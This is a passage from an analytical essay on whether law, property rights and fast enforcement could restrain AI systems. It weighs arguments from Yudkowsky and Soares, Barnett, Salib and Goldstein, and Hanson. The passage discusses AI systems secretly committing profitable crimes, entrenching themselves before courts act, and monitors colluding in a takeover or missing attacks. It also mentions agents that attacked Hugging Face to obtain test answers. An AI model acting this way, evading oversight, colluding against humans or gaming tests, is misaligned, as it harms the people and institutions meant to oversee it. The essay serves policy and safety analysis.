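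Assadi doubts that AI systems could trust each other so easily. Neural networks are hard to understand, even for the systems that run on them, and either party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. He also points out that organisations of very different sophistication are already subject to the same law. Amazon, for example, doesn't seize the stock of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far better organised than he is.

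But Amazon does not run the police or the courts, and the ice cream seller can vote. He is safe partly because people like him still hold much of the power, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect to change. Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI overtakes everyone else, if AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property rights, or if they agree to recognise only one another's. His personal estimate, based on data he calls extremely noisy, is a 5 to 10 percent chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves without needing more chips.

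### The speed objection

Yudkowsky and Soares's case is mainly about power. An objection based on speed would make four claims:

1. Some AI systems will want to break the law.
2. They can entrench themselves before a court or agency stops them.
3. Nobody else will stop them sooner.
4. The prospect of a later penalty will not deter them.

If all four are true of the same system, the law will not restrain it. A system that is disposed to break the law but too weak to entrench itself is an ordinary law enforcement problem.

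### Will some AI systems want to break the law?

"Want" here only has to mean that a system pursues a goal that breaking the law would serve. In this sense, the claim is already true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the objection holds only if a system is willing to commit crimes serious enough to help it take control, and those agents were only looking for test answers.

Barnett thinks the right laws would give most AI systems little reason to go so far. His example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it can hold money, it can buy them. If it stole them, it might be switched off and get no more.

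A commenter on Barnett's essay replies that the AI could get even more paperclips by both owning property and committing profitable crimes without getting caught. The commenter argues that humans mostly don't look for such opportunities because they strongly want to fit in with the people around them, and that AI systems may not share this trait. Whatever the law forbids, some systems will gain by secretly doing it. Barnett agrees, but thinks these systems would be a small minority.

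A small minority of AI systems may be enough to pose a threat. If 1 percent of a thousand independent systems were willing to attempt a takeover, there would be ten attempts. But the other 990 might own property and have good reason to help stop them. Giving AI systems a stake in the legal order therefore probably does more to recruit defenders than to eliminate attackers.

### Can they entrench themselves in time?

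This is the most uncertain of the four claims, since estimates of the time to entrenchment range from months to decades. The best reason to expect a long delay is that power depends on slow physical work. An AI that disabled humanity would have to run the power stations, repair the computers and make new chips without us. Salib and Goldstein note that people are still far better than machines at handling complicated objects, such as laundry. They expect this advantage to shrink, but think it could last longer than many people assume.

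An AI could reduce the delay by using factories that already exist. If people have robots run more of them each year, an AI that waited might need to build very little itself. But in the meantime it would have to keep its plans secret and rely on people who could refuse to help.

Legal rights could make it easier for an AI to wait until it was too strong to stop. An AI with the right to own property could openly buy chips, hire workers and gain influence. If it broke no law during that time, even the fastest court would have had no grounds to act. To address this danger, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems from investing in weapons or political influence, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight. They would also require AI systems to report how they use their computing power. These rules would give a court a reason to act early, but response time would matter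 again because someone would have to detect a breach and enforce the rules before the AI became too strong.

### Will anyone faster stop them?

Companies often act long before a court does, as Hugging Face did when it cut off its own network. The law can work in advance by making developers, banks and cloud providers liable for carelessness or requiring them to take precautions. A judge may take three years to decide a case about a firewall, but a firewall that a company installed for fear of such a case works immediately.

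This is probably the best reply to the speed objection, and it fits Hanson's idea that liability will improve products over time. But gradual improvement requires that the manufacturer, the victim and the courts survive the accidents. AISafety.info points out that nobody can switch to a competing product after the first one has dismantled the courts. The companies may also fail to intervene, as OpenAI did when its staff let the test continue after the June alert, and an agent on hijacked computers may not need their services.

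Other AI systems might enforce rules that people had written beforehand, by watching for suspicious behaviour and disconnecting an agent within seconds. AI already helped Hugging Face analyse the July attack, though people still decided how to respond.

The usual reply is that AI monitors might side with the systems they are supposed to police. If AI systems found it easier to trust each other than to trust people, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, a monitor might join a takeover instead of reporting it. A monitor could also simply miss an attack. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of attacks will get past both. If they are copies of the same model, they may both miss the same 10 percent. Monitors from several developers would therefore be safer than many copies of one, unless the developers trained them so similarly that they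 missed the same attacks.

### Can a later penalty deter them?

Under present law, penalties give an AI system almost no reason to behave. Salib and Goldstein explain that a system whose goals differ from its owner's already expects the owner to shut it down or retrain it, so a court cannot threaten it with anything much worse.

An AI that owned property would have something to lose. The commenter on Barnett's essay imagines one that could profit from a secret crime, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Suppose it has $1 million, would double its money if it succeeded, and would lose everything if caught. On average it would end up with $1.2 million, so the crime would be profitable. If the chance of getting caught rose to 60 percent, the average would fall to $800,000, and the crime would no longer be profitable. It would still be unprofitable if the penalty came two years later,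 as long as the AI still had assets a court could take.

The deterrent fails if the crime puts the AI beyond the court's reach. The police might then know who was responsible and still be unable to collect anything. Salib and Goldstein would set penalties according to how much an offence helped an AI become ungovernable, even if no harm had resulted yet. The principle is sensible, but that help would be hard to measure, and the court would have to collect the penalty before the AI became ungovernable.

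Later penalties therefore largely fail to deter AI systems today, partly because of how the law treats those systems. Giving them new rights could make such penalties effective against systems that remain fairly weak, but not against a system that expects to escape punishment altogether.

### Speed and power

Speed matters most when an actor is still weak enough to stop but will later become too strong to stop. The table compares this case with two others.

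| The actor's strength | Slow court | Fast court |
|---|---|---|
| Stays weaker than those who enforce the law | Can still stop it, after more harm | Can stop it sooner |
| Weaker now, but stronger within months | Comes too late | May stop it in time |
| Already stronger | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it |

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on the website LessWrong, explains why the last row looks so hopeless. On this account, law works because a large group commits to siding with whoever is attacked, so even a strong attacker faces a stronger coalition. Law keeps working as long as those who hold most of the power support it. An actor more powerful than everyone else combined needs no allies and has no reason to fear the law.

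But according to the essay, the law might still hold once AI systems are stronger than people. If power is spread among many AIs, organising a majority against humans may be as hard as organising one against any other minority is today. Conspirators would risk exposure every time they approached a new ally, and each would have to wonder who the next victim might be.

The danger is greater when society has an obvious dividing line, because potential conspirators can then guess who will take which side. The essay therefore warns against having different laws for humans and AIs. This is a problem for Salib and Goldstein, who would give AIs some of the rights people have, deny them others, such as broad rights to privacy and reproduction, and impose special duties on them. Such rules might keep AIs weaker for longer, but they would also make the line between humans and AIs clearer.

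Salib and Goldstein use an example to show how power affects the incentive to keep the peace. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so it should prefer any peaceful division that gives it more. If instead the AIs have a 95 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2 percent, they can expect about 93 percent from fighting, and peace would have to give them more than that.

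Speed can change the odds in this calculation, although nothing in it refers directly to courts. If the AIs' 95 percent chance depended on surprise, a quick response might reduce it to 50 percent, and they could then expect only 49 percent from fighting. If that chance depended on better weapons, a quicker court would make no difference. In his interview with Filan, Salib accepts that the model does not apply to an AI with nothing to fear from humans.

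### What would instant enforcement settle?

If somebody could detect and trace every crime and send the police or their software to stop it, all within one second, secret crimes would no longer be worthwhile, and a weak AI could not entrench itself by stealing money or computers. This would settle most of the argument between Barnett and the commenter in Barnett's favour. But the mice in Yudkowsky and Soares's city would be no safer, because the police there would still be human.

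People would also still disagree about whether one AI or many will hold power. Hanson's view depends on gradual progress by many developers, and Assadi's depends on many AI systems needing to trust each other. If a single AI became stronger than everyone else, instant enforcement would work only where that AI allowed it.

Another dispute is whether people will have anything to sell to AIs. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could benefit from hiring people even if it were better at every job. They imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is short of computer chips. It might pay people to maintain its machines so that it could use every chip for mathematics. If it were short of energy instead, feeding and housing people would use up the resource it most needed, and it would do better to seize the power supply. Faster courts would not change whether chips or energy were the scarce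 resource.

The law could also change. Hanson notes that newcomers in a democracy might vote to overturn the laws that protect existing residents. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, but they worry that human governments might tax AIs so heavily that their property rights would mean little. Either side could lose its property legally, and instant enforcement would only speed up the loss.

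Enforcement also would not settle whether shared law is enough without shared values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that an AI that wanted people to have good lives would be far better for them than one that only traded with them. Hanson points out in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that different tastes can sometimes reduce conflict, since people who prefer mountain views do not bid up the price of a house by the sea. But an AI that cared only about paperclips would have no reason to support someone who had neither useful skills nor savings. A law that protects property helps Hanson's retirees, who can live on what they own, but does little for people who own nothing.
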